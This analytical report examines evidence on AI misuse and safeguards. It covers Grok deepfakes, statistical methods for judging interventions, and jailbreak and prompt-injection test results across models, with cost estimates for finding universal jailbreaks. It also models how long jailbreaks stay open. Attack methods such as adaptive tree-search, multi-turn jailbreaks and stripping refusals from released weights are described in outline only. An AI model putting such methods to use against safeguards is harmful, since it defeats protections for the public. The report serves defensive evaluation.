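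Grok's website and app also produced far more explicit images than its account on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January, and the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. There is no matching sample from before the restrictions, so these conversations don't show whether people moved from X to the website and app.

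Later reports confirm that misuse continued, but none repeats the January measurement, so they can't show whether the share on X stayed below 10%. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK) reports that in June, Wired looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised deepfakes. This isn't a misuse rate, because people choose which creations to make public. In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law.

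### Interrupted time series

Regular counts over several months would have allowed a better test. An interrupted time series analysis uses the period before a safeguard to predict what would have happened without it, then compares that prediction with the later counts. For weekly counts of misuse, a common model is:

log(expected count) = *a* + *b* × week + *c* × after + *d* × weeks since the safeguard + log(exposure)

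- The baseline, *a*, is the log of the misuse rate at week zero.
- The trend, *b*, is the weekly change in the log of the rate before the safeguard. A value of 0.02 means growth of about 2% a week.
- The change of level, *c*, is the immediate effect. The variable "after" is 0 before the safeguard and 1 from then on.
- The change of slope, *d*, shows whether misuse grows faster or more slowly than it did before. The number of weeks since the safeguard is 0 until it starts.
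- The log of exposure makes the expected count double when use doubles, so that the other terms describe the rate.

Suppose misuse is growing by 2% a week and has reached 300 cases per million requests when a developer installs a filter. The rate drops at once to 150, so the change of level, *c*, is the log of one half, or about −0.69. Attackers then learn to evade the filter, and the rate grows by 5% a week. The change of slope, *d*, is the log of 1.05/1.02, or about 0.029. After 24 weeks (0.69 divided by 0.029), misuse is back to where it would have been without the filter, which an analyst who estimated only the change of level would miss.

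The method can't isolate the safeguard's effect if something else happens at the same time, because the change in level then includes the effects of both events. A new detector introduced with the safeguard causes the same problem. If people respond before the start date, as they did when Australia announced its restrictions on alprazolam, the baseline already includes part of the effect. When there is no clear start date, as with X's block, the analyst can exclude the transition period.

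The model has four unknowns, so fitting it also requires at least two measurements before the safeguard and two after it, and more to judge how much the counts vary by chance. AI Forensics' shares provide one before and one after. Even in a long series, neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so an analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the estimates.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the earlier trend would have continued, because much of the surge in Grok's image output was a fad, and interest in a fad declines even without a safeguard. Output rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next. If it had risen 14-fold again, Grok would have produced 62 million images in the following nine days, and the paywall would appear to have prevented nearly all of them.

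### The ChatGPT update of June 2023

An older example depends on this assumption. In June 2023, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak. Cebrian and colleagues, who also made the forecast of AI incidents to 2030, used a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from online communities, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They plotted the observed number of prompts, which fell after the update, alongside a rising projection of what would have happened without it. They treat the update as a kind of regulation by a company, and the gap between the curves as an illustration of its "tangible impact".

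The fall is consistent with a successful safeguard, but the projection doesn't establish that the update caused it. Cebrian and colleagues don't give the model behind the rising curve or a range of error. If they counted by month, they had only six full months of data before the update, all from the first year of a fashionable product. Interest in jailbreaks could have levelled off without the update. A change in a forum's rules, or students leaving for the summer, would also reduce the number of posts.

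The number of prompts that people share is also a poor measure of misuse, because it doesn't show how often the prompts were used or whether they worked. It's even unclear whether an effective update should raise or lower the count, since disabling old jailbreaks gives people a reason to write and share new ones. If the count had risen after June, that could equally have been read as a sign that the update was working.

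Two other comparisons would be more convincing. Testers could run the same prompts against the versions from before and after the update to isolate its effect on the attack success rate. They could also count prompts aimed at other companies' chatbots over the same months. If that count fell just as much, the ChatGPT update was probably not the cause.

### Building a comparison from other series

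Synthetic control is a systematic way to make that second kind of comparison. Instead of extending a trend, the analyst builds a stand-in for the affected series from others that the intervention did not touch:

synthetic count = *w*₁ × series 1 + *w*₂ × series 2 + …

The weights *w* can't be negative and must add up to one. The analyst chooses them so that the synthetic series follows the real one as closely as possible before the intervention, then keeps them fixed. Suppose that before the intervention a forum section receives 800 posts a week, and two other sections receive 1,000 and 500. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 800. If the other sections receive 1,100 and 450 posts afterward, the synthetic count is 840, and if the real count is 1,200, the estimated effect is 360 extra posts a week. A real analysis matches many weeks, so a good fit is less likely to be a coincidence.

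*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated, and requires platforms to remove them. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

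If these events had deterred people, deepfake activity should have fallen on other sites too. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of posts, up to September 2025, from the message board 4chan and two pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. On each site, they compared the sections for deepfakes and AI-generated images with sections for other kinds of pornography.

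To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran placebo tests. They treated each of the other sections in turn as if it were the affected one, and measured how far it diverged from its own synthetic control after the events, relative to before. In the table, rank 1 means that no other section diverged as much as the affected one by this measure.

| Site and section | Counted each week | Average gap per week | Placebo rank |
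|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The deepfake section of Website A received an average of about 1,500 posts a week over the study, and the 4chan board received about 10,000. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on that board and found that 86% asked for someone to make explicit fake images of a person.

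The increases on Website A and in the AI section of Website B are unlikely to be due to chance. The 4chan result is weaker, because a rank of 1 out of 10 would occur by chance one time in ten. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlaps with the two events.

What caused the increases is much less certain than that they happened. The House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes were a week apart, and the method can't separate their effects. Activity on Website A began to rise above its synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis to that deadline, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week. This confirms that the section grew unusually fast but doesn't show which event, if any, was responsible.

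Better AI tools are another possible explanation. The comparison sections mostly contain real photographs and videos, so they can't show how much deepfake activity would have grown as generators improved. The pattern on Website B fits this explanation. MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets, so its displaced users should have increased activity in the sections for fakes and celebrities. Activity didn't rise significantly in either section, but it did in the AI section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that some users may simply have changed how they labelled their posts.

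The size of the increase also suggests that displaced users don't explain all of it. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes. Over the site's seven years, that is about 134 a week, less than a fifth of the gap on Website A alone. Unless the site was far busier at the end than on average, its users can't account for most of the increase. The study of the three forums is good evidence that a new law and the loss of a major site did not reduce activity there, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

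### When does a restriction lower the total?

Displacement can be measured by dividing the increase in misuse that a restriction causes elsewhere by the decrease where it applies. A ratio of 0 means that the prevented misuse disappeared, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it moved elsewhere.

Many studies measure only the decrease. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies that found bans reduced activity and toxic posts on the platform that imposed them, and others that found users active elsewhere. Their closest parallel is from 2018, when two large American sites for sex advertising closed two weeks after Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking. Within months, adverts increased, and so did visits to foreign sites beyond the reach of US law. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after the social network Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

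Grok is probably a case in which the public total did fall. By Oh's counts, output on X dropped by about 6,200 images an hour. The five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour in early January, so to replace the lost images they would have had to grow about 80-fold. 4chan could not have absorbed them either. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 24,105 AI-made explicit images and videos of real people on its adult requests board over 41 days from 27 January, or about 25 an hour. Even if all of these had come from former Grok users, they would replace less than half a percent of the decrease. (Cui and colleagues counted only explicit material, whereas many of Grok's pictures showed bikinis.)

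This conclusion could change if private use were counted. Grok's website and app continued to work, and nobody outside xAI knows how many images they produced. People can also run open models on their own computers, where X's restrictions have no effect. Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, made over 42% of the images on the 4chan board, and the open model Wan made two thirds of the videos.

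Grok and the forums may differ because their users were already making different amounts of effort. Grok could undress someone from a single reply, and many of its users may have lost interest once they had to pay or go to another site. Regulars on a deepfake forum are more committed and often know where else to go. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of active producers sustained the 4chan board and taught newcomers how to make such images. The most prolific producer made 780 items.

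Restrictions that apply only in some countries could provide better evidence. Tabahriti reports in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* that Grok's image tools no longer let British users view, make or share pornography, a change that Ofcom announced in October 2026. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. For each restriction, researchers could combine data from countries where it doesn't apply to estimate how much misuse Britain or the EU would have had without it. They would need counts for each country that include private use of the app, and only xAI could supply them.

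## Are newer AI systems harder to misuse?

Outsiders who don't have a company's own counts of misuse have to test how easy a system is to misuse by attacking it themselves and recording how long it takes, what it costs or how often it works. These tests measure only the success share, *s*. They show that some recent systems are far harder to break than earlier ones, especially for requests about biological weapons. But newer systems are not always harder to break, and skilled attackers still get past the best defences.

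### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each system for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in this case requests concerning biological misuse. The first system took 10 minutes to break because an attack that was already public worked on it. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to invent a new attack. Both jailbreaks worked about equally well, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

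The institute credits the progress partly to extra layers of defence around the model. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers against written rules about what is allowed. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that a version of these classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system. Determined people could still succeed despite the low rate in the automated test: within days, four had got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

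It's tempting to read the institute's two times as a trend. If the time rose 40-fold every six months, the next system would take about 280 hours to break, and the one after that about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Nothing like this seems to have happened. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, some of them within hours. (Developers defend biology more heavily than cybersecurity, so the two cases are not quite alike.)

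A line fits any two points perfectly, so two points can't show how much the times vary around it, and they could vary a lot by chance. If experts have the same chance of success in every hour of work, a system that takes them 7 hours on average will take less than 45 minutes about one time in ten, and more than 16 hours equally often. The testers also had six more months of practice before attacking the second system, which would make the real improvement larger than 40-fold. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from developers who put very different amounts of effort into safeguards.

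That last possibility matters because the differences between systems of the same age are also large. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives rough times for several comparisons:

| What differs | Weaker defence | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, both models recent | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
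| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

Developers differ by a factor of 10 and types of request by a factor of 30. Comparing a careful developer's older system with a careless developer's newer one could easily suggest that safeguards are getting worse. Biological misuse is easier to guard against partly because fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, so a filter can be strict without annoying many users. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

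More capable models tend to be slightly harder to attack, but the difference is small compared with what developers achieve by investing in safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), which means that capability accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness in a straight-line fit. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

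### Why nobody can patch released weights

A company that runs its own model can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model, adding a filter or banning the user. It loses these options when it releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep the old copy. The filters are separate programs, so a user can leave them out, and a little further training removes the model's tendency to refuse. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

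There is therefore no reason to expect the proportion of misuse attempts that succeed on a released model to fall over time. It can rise as people share better methods for removing safeguards, and a safer successor doesn't help if attackers keep using the old version. The institute reports early evidence that developers can leave some harmful knowledge out of the training data. This would protect every copy, but it is still unclear how well it works in practice.

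### A universal jailbreak for $58

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compare a model with their own previous version. That makes it hard to tell whether an improved model is better than its rivals. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against flagship models from four developers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as a false persona, a coded message or a standard follow-up question. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

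Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack went through up to three rounds in each domain:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain. The last column gives an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find such an attack by random search.

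| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The differences between developers are even larger here than in the institute's tests. Biology was again the best-defended domain, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for it on any of the four models. Timm and colleagues think the two models without universal jailbreaks benefited from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to ChatGPT Agent that July.

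FAR.AI also tested three older models, which provides more direct evidence on whether newer ones are harder to misuse. Among the expert attacks in biology, the number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed the same or rose, and the random search found more overall for Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so the test can't show whether the successors are much safer or slightly worse.

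### What it means to find nothing

The costs for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are censored observations, because the search ended before finding anything and the true cost is known only to be above a limit. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Entering $14,200 as the actual cost would make the safest models look weaker than they are, and leaving those models out would be worse. A statistical model can include both known and censored costs by using the probability density at *c* for a known cost *c*, and the probability that the cost is greater than *c* for a cost censored at *c*.

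A search that finds no universal jailbreaks also puts an upper limit on how common they can plausibly be. If each attack has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3% and smaller when *p* is higher, so 0.3% is the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Timm and colleagues use the same rule for their cost limit. With no successes the estimated cost would be infinite, so they calculate it as if the search had found about three.

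The building blocks can form more than 100 million attacks, so at a rate of 0.3%, the search could have missed more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound also applies only to the random attacks. The expert chose the other 500 because they seemed likely to work, so their failure is encouraging, but it can't be used to bound the rate across all possible attacks.

The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, whose wording doesn't depend on how the model replies. It left out methods that adjust the prompt after each refusal because these cost much more to run. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute do use such methods, and they broke both of the OpenAI models on which FAR.AI found nothing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious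 cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version than the institute did.

Errors by the automated judge could also hide a successful attack, though they probably don't explain the zeros. When people checked 600 answers, they found that FAR.AI's judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. But the 600 answers included 200 chosen at random from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second check, people found no successful jailbreaks among those.

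### Old attacks on new models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models of different ages, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, using 60 harmful questions for each method. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family.

They used one judge throughout, which matters because switching judges alone can greatly change a success rate, as Nguyen and colleagues showed. The judge first picks out the parts of an answer that are relevant to the harmful question, then decides whether they answer it completely. It agreed with people on 95% of 330 difficult cases. But the answers in those cases all came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge may be less accurate on answers from newer models.

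The decline could mean that newer models have become better at recognising harmful requests in any form. It could also mean that developers trained their models against these 11 methods. JailMeter can't distinguish between the two explanations because all the methods were public. Doing so would require testing the models with attacks that the developers had not seen.

The way the researchers prepared the attacks also favours newer models. They wrote the prompts with the help of two older models, Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, and used the same prompts on all 12 models. Some of the methods are meant to tailor prompts to the model being attacked. PAIR, for example, has an attacking model rewrite its prompt after each refusal until the target complies. A prompt adjusted to an old model's refusals may fail on a new model only because the new model refuses differently. A real attacker would run PAIR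 again on the new model.

Low jailbreak success rates don't always come from good safeguards. Huang and colleagues found that complicated jailbreaks sometimes failed on small models because the models couldn't follow the instructions. As models become more capable, they lose this accidental protection.

Attacks that adapt are a better test of general robustness than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used both kinds on three Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks disguised the request with codes, role-play and similar tricks. In a persuasion attack, another AI model rewrote the request once to make it more convincing. In a tree search attack, the attacking model tried several versions, kept the most promising and rewrote them again. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five AI judges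 considered the answer harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked on the two models tested against them, while tree search still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests. This suggests that much of the decline in JailMeter comes from defences against known, fixed attacks. There was also some general improvement, since Fable 5 resisted all three kinds of attack better than Opus 4.8. On tree search, though, most of the improvement came from Fable 5 replying less often. It replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus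 4.8.

The combined success rate then tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Some of the rise may be due to the attacking model, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker that may have been more persuasive. The results therefore can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards got worse. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 as well would show how much of the rise it caused. Real attackers do get better tools, so the higher rate may be closer to what Fable 5.1 would face in use.

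Other tests also find that resistance to simple attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to persistent ones. *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models by the network equipment company Cisco, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single message and 24.68% of the time over several messages. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. *SoK* (2026), a review that compares models released from 2023 to 2025, found that some later models resist jailbreaks much better on average, but advanced attacks that use several messages or combine several methods still succeed more than half the time.

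A model's settings can affect how easily it is misused as much as its version does. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks over several messages on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied only the instructions given to a model, such as to act as an expert or use a casual tone. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of these instructions made the attack succeed more often than with no special instruction. A fair comparison of two releases therefore requires testing both under the same settings, or each under several.

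### Prompt injection from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

The clearest series of results from a developer concerns prompt injection. In the version tested here, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, and hopes that the model will obey them instead of its user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for models released between late 2025 and July 2026. If each score is the share of attacks that a model resisted, the success rates were:

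| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

The tests appear to be the same for every model in the table. OpenAI used recent versions of the older models for its comparisons and warns that the values may differ slightly from those in earlier system cards. A series built from each model's original system card might therefore mix versions of the models or the tests.

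This is good evidence of improvement against the attacks in the tests. The test with connected services can't measure further progress, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had perfect scores. OpenAI also already knew about the attacks, so its developers could prepare for them. At a 9% success rate per try, an attacker would still have a 61% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

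In August 2026, OpenAI added a test with GPT-Red, an AI model that learns to find new attacks by practising against other models. The test is closer to what a real attacker does, but GPT-Red is designed to keep improving. If OpenAI always uses the latest version, a future model could get a worse score than GPT-5.6 even if it is safer. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a copy of the current GPT-Red and running it on every new release.

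The same system card shows much less progress on jailbreaks. OpenAI tests the model without its filters against attackers who adapt during a conversation, and GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. On severe biology requests, 5.7% of its replies were unsafe, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 but down from 10% for GPT-5.2. It wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have accepted slightly more unsafe replies in return for far fewer unnecessary refusals.

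This tradeoff can make sense if other safeguards catch the unsafe replies. GPT-5.6 Sol has a new safeguard that monitors the model's internal activity and pauses an answer that seems to be turning harmful while a second check determines whether to block it. The model may therefore have become slightly easier to misuse for biology while the whole product became harder to misuse. If so, tracking only the model over time would show the wrong trend for the product.

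## What happens when attackers and defenders both keep adapting?

Outside the laboratory, attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks, and developers block the ones they notice. The misuse rate therefore depends partly on how often new jailbreaks appear and how long each one works.

### A detector that nobody updated

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the rest. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

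Out of 1,000 jailbreaks, the number the detector misses rises from 2 to 55. This hardly affects a count of attempted attacks, since the detector still records 945 of them. It matters far more for misuse, because only the attacks that get past a filter can succeed, and about 27 times as many now get past it.

One remedy is to have people label new requests every week and retrain the detector, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues instead had the detector label each week's new requests itself, then retrained it as if those labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this weekly self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4%, averaged over the whole test, to 0.3%, and retraining on correct labels did no better.

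Self-training works when jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose people reword a familiar jailbreak, and the detector gives the new version a 70% chance of being a jailbreak. It labels the request correctly, and retraining on that label prepares it for the next rewording. But if an attack looks completely different, the detector may give it only a 10% chance and label it harmless. Retraining on its own wrong label then makes the mistake harder to correct. This may have happened when Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

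They also tried two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, which search for text that makes a model comply. Neither was in the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

A slower method caught 51% and 79% of them. It looks for requests that led to a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question and attaches it to ten other harmful questions. If the model then gives at least five different kinds of harmful answer, the method flags the text as a jailbreak. This works on unfamiliar wording because it tests how the text affects the model. But it wrongly flags up to 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could add the new attacks to the detector's training data.

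The 0.3% is probably too optimistic as a forecast. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it could reword a request until it passed, and self-training would then teach the detector to classify that wording as harmless.

The data also favour self-training because the detector is repeatedly tested on wording it has seen before. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks, 3,000 come from a simulation based on 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. The simulation draws ten texts a day and is more likely to pick those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. Each text appears about 40 times on average, with different harmful requests attached.

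Jailbreaks are also much rarer in real use than in this dataset, where they make up 17% of requests. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 of them (0.27%). At that rate, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 273 jailbreaks and 100 harmless requests in every 100,000. More than a quarter of the jailbreak labels would be wrong, compared with about 0.5% in the test. Self-training may work less well with that many errors.

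### Repairing a filter from one example

Once a developer has noticed a new kind of jailbreak, a single example may be enough for a good repair. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed an early version of this idea. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a filter that checks requests before the model sees them. Their most successful method had four steps:

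1. Observe one successful example of each kind of jailbreak.
2. Have a language model describe the trick in the example and write about 1,000 variants, spread across many harmful requests.
3. Retrain the filter on these variants and an equal number of harmless requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless requests as it did before.

The researchers then tried the same kinds of jailbreak with harmful requests that they had not used in training, and the success rate fell more than 240-fold. When they altered the jailbreaks, for example by writing a coded request in Morse instead of a simple letter-shifting code, the success rate fell more than 15-fold. With these reductions, an attack that had worked 30% of the time would work about 0.1% of the time, or 2% if altered.

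Most of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on copies of the original examples alone, unaltered and altered attacks still succeeded an average of 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants of each kind, the average was about 1.3%.

Retraining slightly raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, an increase Peng and colleagues call minimal. However, the harmless requests used for retraining and testing all came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have partly adapted to that collection, so users of another product might see more unnecessary refusals.

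The 15-fold fall is a better guide to real use than the 240-fold one, but it may still be too high. The researchers chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired filter and design an attack around it. They also assume that someone notices a jailbreak after the model has answered, so the experiment measures how well a repair works but not how soon a developer would start on it.

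Developers fix known jailbreaks, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, and some companies want continuous testing. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager 1Password, said in March 2026 that every model update or prompt change should automatically trigger a set of test attacks. But there is little public data on how long jailbreaks keep working, so the inputs to the following model are invented.

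### How many jailbreaks are open at once?

Suppose a jailbreak is "open" from the day an attacker finds it until the developer stops it from working. Then, on average:

open jailbreaks = discovery rate × average time to repair

The average number of jailbreaks open at any time equals the rate at which attackers find them multiplied by the average time each stays open. If attackers find two a month and each is open for half a month, one is open on average. This formula, known as Little's law, also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how many arrive each hour and how long they stay.

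When an average of one vulnerability is open, at least one is open only 63% of the time. This assumes that discoveries arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), so the chance that none is open is *e*⁻ᴺ, where *N* is the average number open. Cutting the repair time to two days lowers *N* from 1 to 0.13 and the chance that at least one is open to about 12%.

The time to repair a jailbreak includes the time before the developer notices it. If noticing takes 13 days and fixing takes two, halving the fixing time only shortens the total from 15 days to 14. Finding jailbreaks sooner would help much more, which is a reason to run a monitor for unfamiliar attacks even if it gives many false alarms. Release schedules can add delay. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for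 stable updates. A fix that is ready at a random point in such a cycle waits a week on average.

It's important to measure repair time by the mean rather than the median. If a developer fixes nine out of ten jailbreaks in a day each but takes 141 days to fix the tenth, the mean is 15 days. Reporting only the median, which is one day, would make repairs look much faster.

Jailbreaks may also arrive in batches, because one new trick often has many versions. If attackers find four at once every two months on average, and each stays open for half a month, the average number open is still one. But the chance that any is open falls from 63% to 22%, because the four are mostly open at the same time.

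### Better attackers and failed repairs

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks can increase the number of discoveries without helping attackers. Suppose a reward attracts researchers who immediately report what they find, and they find half of the jailbreaks that attackers would otherwise have found. The developer receives more reports, but attackers find one new jailbreak a month instead of two, and the chance that one is available to them falls from 63% to 39%.

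Better tools for attackers raise the discovery rate too, and FAR.AI's automated search was already cheap on some models. If discoveries grow by 10% a month, attackers who find two flaws a month today will find 6.3 a month in a year. To keep the average number of unrepaired flaws at one, the developer would have to cut the repair time from 15 days to less than five.

Repairs can also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair ordinary software. After a defending agent had stopped the original attack, the researchers tried other attacks on the same software, and at least one worked in 92 of 524 checks (17.6%). Some checks took place before the defender had finished, and many came from the same sessions, so 17.6% is only a rough estimate of how often finished repairs fail. If the same share of jailbreak repairs failed,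 and each new repair attempt took as long as the first, a lasting repair would take 21% longer on average.

| Case | Discoveries a month | Average days open | Open on average | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 15 | 1.00 | 63% |
| Repair in two days | 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Start, with 17.6% of repairs failing | 2 | 18.2 | 1.21 | 70% |
| Repair in two days, with 17.6% failing | 2 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 15% |
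| After a year of 10% monthly growth | 6.3 | 15 | 3.14 | 96% |
| Same growth, repair in two days | 6.3 | 2 | 0.42 | 34% |

In these examples, failed repairs matter much less than growth in discoveries. Fast repair still helps after a year of growth, but with the same repair time, a jailbreak is nearly three times as likely to be open as it was at the start.

The table uses the same repair speed however many jailbreaks there are, but repairs slow down if the same few people have to check every report. In a standard queueing model, a team that can handle ten reports a month takes an average of six days to finish each one, including waiting time, if five arrive a month, and 30 days if nine arrive. This 80% increase in reports raises the average number waiting or in progress from one to nine.

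*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist in curl, a widely used data transfer tool that Stenberg maintains. The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. Reports later came back in large numbers and were mostly of good quality, so people with cheap tools can evidently keep finding flaws at a high rate without rewards. Stenberg says that assessing each report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

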